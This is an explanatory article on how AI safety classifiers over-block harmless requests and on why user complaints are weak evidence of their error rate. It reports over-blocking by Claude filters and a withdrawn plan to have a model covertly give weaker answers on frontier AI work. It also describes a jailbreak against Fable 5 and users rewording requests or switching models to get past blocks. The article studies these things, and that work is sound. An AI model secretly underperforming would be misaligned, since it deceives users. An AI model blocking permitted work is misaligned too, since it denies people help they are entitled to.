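# User reports as evidence for recalibrating over-strict AI safety filters

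## How safety filters work and what counts as a wrongful block

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to decline dangerous requests. Some now also use a safety filter, or classifier, a separate automated system that scores the traffic between user and model for danger and can stop the model from responding. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, runs filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons and with cyberattacks. Safety filters let some harmful requests through and stop some harmless ones, such as a patient's question about a lab result or a programmer's routine debugging.

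People often complain when a filter blocks them by mistake. Whether a developer can use these complaints to find where the filter is too strict depends on who complains, who lies, how carefully someone checks, and, more basically, what it means for the filter to be wrong. It can mean that the filter departed from its rules, or that it followed a cautious policy and blocked a harmless user. Anthropic's documents use one term for both.

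### Scores, thresholds and fallbacks

Anthropic's present filters were developed from a design that Sharma, Tong and colleagues described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The design starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for what content is permitted or restricted. Anthropic's summary of the research, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of rules that permit recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model writes a large number of requests and answers to fit the rules. The developers then create more examples by translating these, rephrasing them and rewriting them as jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get round a model's safeguards. Finally, they train another language model on the whole collection to distinguish permitted content from restricted content. Because the finished filter relies on statistical patterns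 in those examples, it can wrongly block a request that the written rules plainly permit.

The filter produces a score, roughly an estimate of the probability that an exchange is harmful, and acts when the score passes a threshold chosen by the developer. In the 2025 system, one classifier scored the incoming request. A second scored the answer token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and cut the answer off at the first score above the threshold, so one spurious spike could end a harmless answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced that risk by smoothing scores over neighbouring tokens. Their system also has two stages. The first is a probe, a calculation on the main model's internal activity that takes little compute. It screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% to a full classifier. For that traffic, the final score is 0.55 times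 the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. A harmless request that triggers only the probe still gets its answer, because the first stage can only escalate a request, not block it.

A block can be a refusal or a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, requests that its filters flagged for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, or for distillation (copying a model's abilities by training on its answers) went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. A fallback counts as a block because the user does not get the model they chose, though Anthropic considers it far better for the user than an outright refusal, and it surely is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives some idea of how much performance is lost. On the Agents' Last Exam benchmark,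 Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. Part of that gap may be because the diverted tasks were harder.

### Error rates and precision

The filter can block a harmful request (a true positive) or miss it, and it can block a harmless request (a false positive) or let it pass. The true positive rate is the share of harmful requests that the filter blocks. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that it blocks. Precision starts from the other end and asks how many of the blocks were right:

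precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

Lowering a filter's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate, so a developer who wants a given filter to catch more harmful content has to accept more wrongful blocks. Sharma and colleagues set this tradeoff explicitly. They tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding fixed limits on false positives. One limit was a rise of half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. That limit was a choice, and a different one would have given a stricter or looser filter from the same training.

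Neither rate alone shows how far to trust a given block, because that also depends on how common harmful requests are. For example, a hypothetical filter might see one million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and block 95% of the harmful ones and 0.05% of the harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 500 | about 999,400 | 999,900 |
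| All requests | about 595 | about 999,405 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 95 ÷ 595, or about 16%, so roughly five in six blocks are of harmless requests. This is still a very good filter, because it misses only five of the 100 harmful requests and blocks only one harmless request in two thousand. Its precision is low because of the base rate, the share of all requests that are harmful. Harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by about ten thousand to one, so even the small fraction blocked by mistake outnumbers the harmful requests caught. If 1,000 of the million requests were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of about 66%, and if only ten were, about 2%. A user who insists that most blocks are mistakes may therefore be right, but that doesn't mean the developer has built a bad filter.

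The same arithmetic explains why a false positive rate that suits one purpose would be unworkable for another. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Fable 5 rate the safety of each conversation just after it answered. At a 1% false positive rate, these ratings flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful. Applied to the invented million, those rates would produce 78 justified flags and about 10,000 unjustified ones. That would be acceptable for a team that uses flags, each with a priority score, to decide what to review, but not for a filter that cuts off answers. The researchers also treated the other classifier's verdict as correct, so a harmless conversation that both systems flagged would have counted as a success.

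### What published refusal rates measure

Developers don't know which live requests were harmless, so they tend to publish a figure that is easier to get, the share of traffic that the filter refuses. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues tested with paid attackers refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and they treated this as a false positive rate. That approximation is reasonable at 44%, because it is implausible that nearly half of Claude's users want weapons, but it can mislead at the lower refusal rates of later systems.

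Anthropic's improved 2025 filter, trained on a constitution about chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points over the model's own refusal rate in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic described this difference, a net 19 conversations, as not statistically significant. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported a different quantity for Constitutional Classifiers++, the share of all queries that the system flagged. It was 0.05% over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, where the filter scores live requests without acting on them.

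*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary of that work, claims more than the figures support when it presents the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop in refusals "on harmless queries". The 0.38%, from 2025, counts added refusals per conversation for a filter against chemical weapons alone. The 0.05%, from 2026, counts flagged queries, harmful and harmless together, for a filter that also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues' own results allow a fairer comparison. Their version of the older two-classifier design refused 0.073% of production traffic, so 0.05% is a cut of about a third. An intermediate version of the new design refused even less, 0.036%. The new system's larger gains were in computing cost and resistance to attack.

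Even a clean refusal rate is not a false positive rate, because it includes correct blocks. The false positive rate must be lower than the refusal rate for any filter that catches harmful requests more often than it blocks requests in general. But the refusal rate gives almost no information about precision, because filters with very different precision can have the same published rate. For example, a refusal rate of 0.05% means 500 blocks per million requests. If 450 of those blocks stopped real attempts to get dangerous help, precision is 90% and the false positive rate is about 0.005%, but if only five did, precision is 1%.

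Block rates per session can't be compared directly with block rates per query. Anthropic said at the launch of Fable 5 that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and 5% is a hundred times the earlier figure of 0.05% of queries. But if each session contained 100 requests, and each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being blocked, about 4.9% of sessions would contain at least one block. Fable 5's filters had a much broader scope than the 2025 ones and were very probably much stricter, but these two figures can't show by how much.

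An average block rate also hides how much blocking varies by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports a test on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, in which Fable 5's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% once the testers counted blocks as failures. The filter must have stopped about four in ten questions to cause that drop. A novelist could use the same model for weeks without a fallback and doubt biologists' complaints.

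### The safety margin

Some of this over-blocking is deliberate. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (post, 30 June 2026), Anthropic explained that it sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign. It calls this range of requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

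There are two arguments for making a filter also block harmless requests that are close to harmful ones. The first is that classifiers miss some harmful requests, and they miss more when the boundary is set close to those requests. The second is that most jailbreaks are narrow and unlock one particular behaviour, so if the filter also blocks nearby harmless behaviour, a successful jailbreak will usually unlock only that. Anthropic's example is a technique that researchers at Amazon had found for getting Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. The US government learned of it and imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic then suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic tested weaker models, found that they could do the same things, and concluded that the technique had unlocked only borderline behaviour. It still trained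 a new classifier against the technique, which stops it in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding and debugging more often.

Both arguments seem sound, but they don't settle how wide the margin should be. The margin blocks people whose requests are harmless, and the June post contains no estimate of how many more harmful requests each widening would catch. Without one, an outsider can accept the case for having a margin but can't tell whether this one is the right size.

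The margin was even wider in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), posted on 7 August, says the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked because a narrower filter would have delayed it by weeks or months. By August, a revised constitution and retraining had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to a weaker model. These requests are beyond the margin because Anthropic intends to block them. It regards them as dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons.

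### Rule errors, margin blocks and correct blocks

A complaint about a block may therefore concern a rule error, a deliberate block inside the safety margin, or a correct block, even if the person complaining is sincere. A rule error is a block of a harmless request that the filter's written rules do not call for. Anthropic's July 2026 post on its cybersecurity filters explains enough of the company's intentions to sort complaints into these categories, at least roughly.

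| Category of use | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing | Block until better access controls exist |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis | Allow |

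Blocking a request for ransomware is correct whether the complaint comes from a would-be extortionist or an honest penetration tester, whose clients pay to have their own systems attacked. Anthropic grants that only context separates legitimate from criminal requests in this category, namely who is doing the work and who authorised it. The wording of a request doesn't settle that, so a filter that read it more accurately would not help the tester. Trusted access, a programme that gives verified people looser filters than the public gets, would help. A blocked scan of public servers most likely falls in the margin, and a blocked debugging session looks like a rule error.

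Anthropic uses the term "false positive" inconsistently. It writes that its filters are not intended to block benign uses and, in the same sentence, that any such blocks are probably false positives "as part of the safety margin". This is hard to make sense of if the company blocks the margin on purpose. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the September successor to Fable 5, Anthropic describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block" and discusses blocks that result from a wide margin separately. Its August post on biology first uses the term for cases where the filter fires on out-of-scope content, but ends by applying it to very low-risk requests that fall within the margin.

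The number of false positives reported can change several times over depending on which sense of the term is used. If 400 of the 500 wrongful blocks in the invented example lay in the margin and 100 were rule errors, the filter produced 100 false positives in the system card's sense and 500 in the sense used in the August post's closing section. If the developer then widened the margin and blocked 300 more harmless requests, the second count would rise to 800 while the first stayed at 100, and the developer could truthfully announce that false positives had not increased. (With Fable 5.1 both counts probably fell, since Anthropic also measured fewer blocks on defensive coding traffic than with Fable 5.) A harmless user loses the same answer either way, so it is better to use "false positive" for both kinds of block and "rule error" for the narrower kind.

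Developers need to distinguish rule errors from margin blocks because different people handle them in different ways. A rule error is a defect, so engineers can add training examples, clarify the rule's wording, retrain the filter, and then check whether it still blocks the request. A margin block is intended, and allowing the request means accepting some added chance that a harmful one also gets through. Whether to accept that chance is a policy decision for whoever is responsible for the risk. An engineer who patches margin complaints one at a time, as if they were bugs, will slowly remove a protection that nobody decided to give up. The decision can be revisited if the filter improves, since margins are wide partly because the filter separates similar cases badly, and a filter that separates them better can use a narrower margin.

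Margin blocks and rule errors can be hard to tell apart in a single case. A score just above the threshold doesn't show whether a cautious threshold or poor training put it there, so someone has to compare the request with the written rules, which change over time. Under the July categories, a request for Fable 5 to look for ordinary vulnerabilities in source code was low-risk dual use, and a block on it was a margin block. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 allows vulnerability discovery in source code for all users but still blocks it in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form of a program, where the technique more often serves attackers. If the filter stopped the same source-code request in September, that was most likely a rule error. A complaint that leaves out the date and the model could describe either kind of block.

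## How users report a block and what the report contains

To sort a complaint into one of those categories, a reviewer needs the blocked request, the model and date, the filter's decision and some idea of what the user was trying to do. The developer has the filter's decision, but only the user knows the purpose of the work. A good report connects the two by including either the conversation itself or a request ID, a code that lets the developer find the exchange in its records. Anthropic and OpenAI provide several channels for reports, and some make this connection much better than others.

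### Feedback buttons and commands

When a Claude app falls back to a weaker model, it shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* invites users to "Send feedback" if a block seems unrelated to the subjects the filters cover, or if the filters keep stopping legitimate work in those subjects. A block on an unrelated subject is probably a rule error, while repeated blocks on legitimate virology are more likely to be deliberate. Anthropic says that reports of incorrectly blocked requests "help us narrow and improve these safeguards," but it doesn't offer to review individual blocks. The user can edit the message and try again, or use the weaker model's answer.

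Users can also click thumbs-down on an answer. Anthropic then stores the entire conversation and the user's style settings for up to five years, but not raw content from connectors, which let Claude read from services such as Google Drive. This is a serious gap because the filters check everything the model reads, including connector content, files and web search results. For example, an accountant might ask Claude to summarise a shared folder that contains a consultant's list of security holes in the firm's software. If the list triggers the filter and the accountant clicks thumbs-down, Anthropic receives the harmless request for a summary but not the list that caused the block.

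Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a /feedback command that sends much more. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, it uploads the full conversation history, including code, and Anthropic keeps the transcript for five years. A reviewer can see how the session led up to the block. But a programmer who wants to complain about one block has to hand over the whole session, and people who work on confidential code may reasonably decline. Claude Code also runs a satisfaction survey, but a bad rating includes none of the conversation unless the user agrees to a separate request to share it.

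Users often have to guess why they were blocked. When Fable 5 launched, the notice in Claude Code said only that the model's measures had "flagged something in this session" and that users could send /feedback, according to a complaint reposted in OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point*. From that wording, users couldn't tell whether the block concerned cybersecurity or biology, or which text had triggered it. A user's report is therefore weak evidence of what caused the block, but it can include information about the user's purpose that the developer can't get from its logs.

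OpenAI offers a thumbs-down control on some responses. It says this feedback helps improve its systems but "does not immediately remove account-level checks". Those checks make a thumbs-down harder to interpret. With some GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI runs an extra safety check either because of the current request or because the account has recently sent many requests about cybersecurity or biology that its systems judged risky. In the second case, the check can run on every request for a while, whatever the subject. A user may therefore give a thumbs-down to a slow answer about holiday plans when the delay was caused by last week's security work, and a reviewer who looked only at the holiday plans would find nothing to correct.

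Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, has its own /feedback command. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent guide, tells users to report a false positive at once because the report "feeds directly into classifier tuning". OpenAI makes the much vaguer claim that thumbs-down feedback helps improve the systems, so it is safer not to assume that any single report changes a filter. The guide also suggests rewording the prompt, switching to another model, or applying for trusted access, which are more likely to help the user soon.

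### Support requests and appeals

Businesses that build on these models usually reach them through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, and get a better explanation of a block than most app users do. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a response that names the policy area, such as "cyber" or "bio", and gives a short explanation, although both fields can be empty. The response also shows that a filter stopped the request. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these blocks from refusals the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text. A complaint that says only "Claude refused" could be about either, and adjusting the filter won't help if the model itself declined.

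Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* told customers to contact API support about any incorrect block and said that feedback improves the filter's accuracy. If a request blocked as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning still fails after rewording, Anthropic asks for the request ID. The document also advised customers to log blocks and look for patterns in the false positives. Such a log could be more useful than individual complaints because it includes blocks that nobody reported, but it helps Anthropic only if the customer shares it.

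OpenAI gives the most detailed instructions. If it repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless or authorised request, the user should send support:

- the exact safety message
- the model and the product
- the date, time and time zone
- the request ID, if there is one
- a brief, redacted description of the task
- the name or ID of the user's organisation, if any

OpenAI tells users to leave out passwords, proprietary data and other sensitive information. The resulting report identifies the organisation and explains the purpose, but contains little of the blocked text. The reviewer has to find that text through the request ID, so the report's usefulness depends on the records linked to that ID.

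None of this is an appeal, meaning a request to reverse a decision. Anthropic has an appeals page with a form for banned accounts, a review button for organisations it has put on hold, and an email address for people who dispute a warning. The page has no form for contesting a single blocked request. The closest alternative is Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form, which security professionals can use to apply for looser filters. In April 2026, a programmer asked Claude Code about options for git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when code changes, and got a block message that linked to this form. The programmer's post, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions on Violative Cyber Content* (2026), shows that the link contained a token, which may let Anthropic match the application to the block. Approval would change how the filter treats the applicant's later requests,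 without establishing that the original block was a mistake.

OpenAI hears appeals against one kind of restriction. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may cut off API customers for seven days if their traffic shows too many signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity. Customers can contact support to ask for access sooner. If a customer has given each of its users a separate identifier, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned. Otherwise it may cut off the whole organisation, including people who sent nothing suspicious. Complaints from those people would be honest but would contain no information about the requests that caused the restriction.

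### Public complaints

Some users complain in public, often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. Claude Code can open a public GitHub issue as part of a /feedback report. The best-known complaint about Fable 5 came from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation. According to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, he reported that Claude Code switched to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of nearly every session, even when the message was "Hello". Hyrax (2026), a software vendor, concluded from the report that the trigger could be in the names of connected tools or in the system prompt, the standing instructions sent with each message.

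Famulare's complaint is stronger evidence than most because the visible input, "Hello", was plainly harmless. Nobody needs to judge whether it is dual-use, so readers can immediately focus on the text that the software adds. Anyone with a similar setup could also try to reproduce the fault, which they couldn't do from a private thumbs-down. But the public couldn't see the filter's score, and someone at Anthropic would still have to work out which part of the input produced it.

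Forum posts tend to contain less information. In 2026, users of Cursor, a third-party code editor that sends requests to Anthropic's models, reported blocks on its forum. *Claude opus 4.7* (2026) reported that the filter had stopped requests as simple as changing a setting from true to false. The forum's template called for a request ID "with privacy disabled", so people who keep the privacy setting on can't easily supply one. In another thread, *Latest upgrade / Request blocked by Anthropic / Linux 3.4.20*, a user complained that it was "not at all clear exactly what was in the request" that had caused the warning. A reply suggested that Anthropic's support team might know.

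As that reply suggests, complaints made through another company's product generally go to people who don't run the filter. In *Request blocked by Anthropic*, a blocked Cursor user was advised to try a different model, explain the goal in the prompt or apply to Anthropic's verification programme. Posting on GitHub brings a complaint closer to the developer but doesn't guarantee an answer. yurukusa (2026), an independent programmer who maintains add-ons for Claude Code, recommends collecting the request IDs of blocked turns and sending them to support. In a separate tracker of public issues, yurukusa listed a group of complaints from May 2026 about mistaken usage-policy blocks. A bot had sorted them into duplicates, and Anthropic had not commented on them. The people who filed them had no way to know whether Anthropic had read them.

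### Blocks that users can't see

Users can report only the blocks they see, and software can easily hide a block. Anthropic's API returns a block with the code for a successful request, so a customer who monitors only for errors will miss it. If the customer uses the API's automatic fallback, a block also sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the weaker fallback model for about an hour. Those responses carry no refusal marker, because no model refused the requests, but each one names the model that wrote it. Someone using the customer's app may see none of this and blame the app for a poor answer.

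Anthropic chose to hide one restriction from the users it affected. When it launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed in a 319-page system card that the model would give deliberately weaker help with frontier LLM development, meaning work on the most advanced language models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* located the statement on page 13, and Willison (2026) quoted the passage at length in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. The restriction covered tasks such as building the systems that train large models and designing AI chips. Fable 5 would not fall back to another model or tell the user. Anthropic would instead alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or fine-tune a small part of the model to make its answers worse.

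Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It argued that recent models can speed up their own development, and that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to build competing models. Enforcing the ban through the model would avoid helping the developers most willing to break those terms.

Objections began within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called the covert loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do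 the same. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared for scientists who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Many critics also said a tool should either do what a user asks or refuse openly.

Anthropic reversed course the next day and apologised. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as requests flagged for cybersecurity and biology already did, and that API customers would get a reason. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company described the original choice as a tradeoff it had got wrong. It wrote that visible safeguards "can be probed", so they have to be robust, which takes time. It said invisible ones can be aimed more narrowly, which had let it release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

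An attacker who sees every block can reword a request until it passes and learn where the boundary lies, so a visible filter needs a wider safety margin. An attacker who can't tell a sabotaged answer from an ordinary mistake learns much less, so a hidden filter can stay closer to the requests it is meant to stop. Anthropic chose to give up this advantage, and its spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

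Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of restriction altogether. In his view, slowing down rival AI research doesn't justify any filter, visible or hidden, though he doesn't dispute that visible filters have to be broader. Whether one agrees depends on how dangerous one thinks faster AI development is, and reports of mistaken blocks can't settle that.

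They do bear on the claim of "very few false positives", which rested entirely on Anthropic's own checks when the restriction was invisible. A student who received subtly bad code for a training system might have spent a week looking for their own mistake, and a thumbs-down would have reached Anthropic as a complaint about a bad answer. Anthropic could have compared such ratings with its record of which answers it had weakened, but the student could never have argued that the filter was wrong. The 0.03% figure doesn't give the false-positive rate, since it counts all affected traffic.

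Later events suggest that making the filter visible caused fewer problems than Anthropic had feared. By September, Anthropic listed frontier LLM development among the categories with its lowest false positive rates, and it charged API customers for those blocks even when they came before any output. The evidence is limited because Anthropic published no rates. Biology was on the same list even though the filters still deliberately blocked a large share of dual-use biology, so Anthropic was probably counting only errors in applying its rules. Visibility at least lets users challenge that count. Anthropic can also narrow a visible filter after launch, as it did with biology in August. It wrote in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* that "All fallbacks are transparent" for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, later models with similar filters.

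### Privacy settings and stored records

Even a user who sees a block may have no way to report it. Anthropic's *Manage user feedback settings on Claude Console* explains how an administrator can turn off thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback for an entire organisation. A setting in Claude Code disables /feedback, and the command is off by default for customers who reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex or Microsoft Foundry. A lack of reports from a hospital that uses one of those services therefore isn't evidence that the filters work well there.

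A report's usefulness depends on what the developer has kept. Anthropic's retention periods vary widely, according to its data usage page and a separate privacy notice.

| Record | How long Anthropic keeps it |
|---|---|
| Conversation sent with a thumbs-down, or transcript sent with /feedback | Up to 5 years |
| Transcript shared after a Claude Code satisfaction survey | Up to 6 months |
| Consumer chat flagged as a violation of the usage policy | Up to 2 years, and its classifier scores up to 7 |
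| Ordinary Claude Code session on a business account | 30 days |
| Claude Code session under zero data retention | Not stored on Anthropic's servers |

Because of these differences, a report that includes the conversation stays useful far longer than one that only points to it. Suppose a business customer's programmer hits a block on 1 July and emails the request ID to support on 5 August. By then the session has been deleted, unless Anthropic had a reason to keep it, and the reviewer has only the programmer's description. Under zero data retention, where the developer discards prompts and answers after processing them, the ID would have been useless from the start.

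OpenAI's API has a version of the same problem. Any customer can temporarily lose access over cybersecurity concerns, but OpenAI also applies extra blocks to individual requests from zero-retention customers. These customers are the most exposed to individual blocks, yet OpenAI is least able to look up their blocked requests.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day data retention for all traffic to its most capable models from 9 June 2026, even for customers who otherwise had zero retention. It said the data would help it defend against new attacks and identify and reduce false positives. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which explains the policy to those customers, gives only the security reasons. For instance, some attacks involve hundreds of slight variations on one prompt and are visible only when a system compares many requests.

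Finding false positives is still a good reason to retain traffic, because stored traffic lets a developer examine blocks that nobody reported. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags possible harm. Blocked requests would presumably qualify. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

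Many regulated businesses found even this unacceptable. In September, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the records for signs of serious misuse, but any flags go to the customer, whose staff confirm real misuse and clear the false positives. Nobody at Anthropic reads the flags, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

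This improves privacy, and it moves knowledge about errors from the developer to its customers. A bank's security team may discover that the monitoring keeps flagging routine fraud research, but Anthropic's staff will learn the details only if the bank passes them on. The same applies to requests that the filters block. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which describes the position in November 2026, says that the company's real-time classifiers continue to apply to all traffic. Eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention for internal work while they wait for the new system. Their employees still run into the filters, and if an employee reports a mistake, the customer must decide whether to send Anthropic the text that would prove it.

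## Why the reports misstate how often the filter is wrong

Even if every report included the full conversation and reviewers judged each one correctly, the developer couldn't use the reports to work out how often its filter is wrong. Users choose whether to report a block, and those who report differ from those who don't. This selection bias can make a filter look better or worse than it is, and collecting more reports in the same way doesn't reduce it.

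### The selection model

Let q be the share of a filter's blocks that are wrongful, in the broad sense that covers both rule errors and margin blocks. It equals one minus the filter's precision. Wrongly blocked users report a block with probability w, and rightly blocked users with probability r. Out of N blocks, the developer can expect:

justified reports = N × q × w

unjustified reports = N × (1 − q) × r

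Dividing the justified reports by all reports cancels N and leaves:

justified share of reports = (q × w) ÷ (q × w + (1 − q) × r)

If both groups report at the same rate, this share equals q. Otherwise it can be much higher or lower than q. The table shows two hypothetical filters that have each blocked 10,000 requests.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of blocks that are wrongful (q) | 20% | 80% |
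| Wrongful blocks | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Reporting rate of wrongly blocked users (w) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Justified reports | 40 | 40 |
| Correct blocks | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Reporting rate of rightly blocked users (r) | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Unjustified reports | 8 | 8 |

Filter A is wrong in one block out of five and Filter B in four out of five, yet both developers receive 48 reports, of which 40 are justified. With ten times as many blocks, each developer would receive 400 justified and 80 unjustified reports but still couldn't tell from them how often its filter is wrong, because two counts can't determine three unknowns (q, w and r). Each developer can be certain only that at least 40 of the 10,000 blocks were wrongful and at least eight were correct, so the wrongful share q lies between 0.4% and 99.92%. An overturn rate, which counts only blocks that someone appealed, has the same weakness.

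In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) simulated a similar problem with ratings of ordinary chatbot answers. They took 20,000 answers that GPT-4 had scored, counted scores of seven or more out of ten as good, sorted the answers by topic, and discarded the roughly half that fitted no topic. They simulated users who rate only some answers, with dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones. About 62% of the answers were good, but only 26% of the simulated ratings were positive. Weighting each topic by its share of traffic raised the estimated share of good answers only to 38%, because dissatisfied users were still over-represented within each topic.

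Morandi and Viswanathan's best model estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%. It started from assumptions about how often satisfied users rate an answer and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. They say an operator can read both off its feedback channel, but this is doubtful, because the number of negative ratings depends both on how many answers are bad and on how readily unhappy users rate them. The assumptions also matched the simulation used to test the model. The model's typical rating rate for satisfied users was 7%, which was also the simulation's average. When the simulated satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to rate, the model was off by 12.5 percentage points, while the plain average was off by only 2.5. Knowing the reporting rates does solve the problem, but the developer has to learn them from something other than the reports.

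### Who complains and who gives up

There is little direct evidence on how often blocked users file reports, so the best guide is what they do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public logs of conversations with 15 language models to measure how often people continue the conversation. Because of randomness in their output, the models sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer the same prompt or a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared these cases, in which the two groups of users differ mainly in whether they met a refusal. Comparing all refused and answered conversations would mislead, because people who send risky prompts are more likely to stop early even when they get an answer.

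Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of model and user group. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The effect depended on the users as well as the model. For the same version of GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points among users from general traffic and 2.9 points in a sample chosen for its risky prompts. In one group of GPT-3.5 users, 78% of messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. About 17% used jailbreak-style tactics, compared with 5% of messages after an answer.

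This evidence is indirect, because Kireyev studied refusals of any kind, mostly to enthusiasts and testers, and didn't record complaints or separate harmless requests from harmful ones. But a user who leaves after a refusal probably won't report it, so many wrongful blocks will produce no report. The GPT-3.5 users also give us reason not to assume that rightly blocked people keep quiet. Even without organised false reporting, someone who tries a request five times may also be likely to complain, and some of these people want exactly what the filter should stop.

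Other users find a way round the block. In a thread on the Cursor forum, *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, one user wrote that only avoiding Opus 4.7 had worked, and that 4.6 was as good as ever. Another found that Sonnet, a different Claude model, was generally fine. Someone else pointed out that having to rephrase may use up more of users' paid credits. These users did complain, though on another company's forum. Many more have presumably switched models without complaining.

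Some people infer the error rate from the kind of person who gets blocked. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported Tim Becker's argument that serious attackers run their own models and would never waste a zero-day (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) by asking Anthropic's public service to write it. Becker concluded that the people blocked are generally defenders. If so, q is high for cybersecurity. The argument is plausible for skilled attackers with secrets to protect, but less skilled attackers have no zero-day to lose and need more help. Defenders are also the most likely to complain under their own names, so the mix of public complainants would look much the same even if most blocks were correct.

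### The rise in complaints about Claude Opus 4.7

In spring 2026, complaints about blocks in Claude Code rose sharply on GitHub. The Register counted them, and *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 Overzealous Safeguards Spark Developer Backlash Over False Positives* repeats its monthly figures. Users filed two or three complaints a month in summer 2025, five to seven in October and November, fewer in December, and about eight a month from January to March. In April, when Anthropic released Opus 4.7, they filed more than 30. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports users' view that the new classifier had caused a surge in false positives.

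They may well be right, but complaints can increase without any change in q. In the selection model, the number of reports is N × (q × w + (1 − q) × r), so it also rises with the number of blocks (N) and with either group's willingness to report (w or r).

The number of blocks rises with the number of users. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $30 billion by April, more than triple the figure at the end of 2025. Revenue isn't a count of users, but if use also tripled, that alone could turn eight complaints a month into 24. But growth doesn't explain why complaints stayed at about eight a month from January to March, when the company was presumably already growing fast, and jumped only in April.

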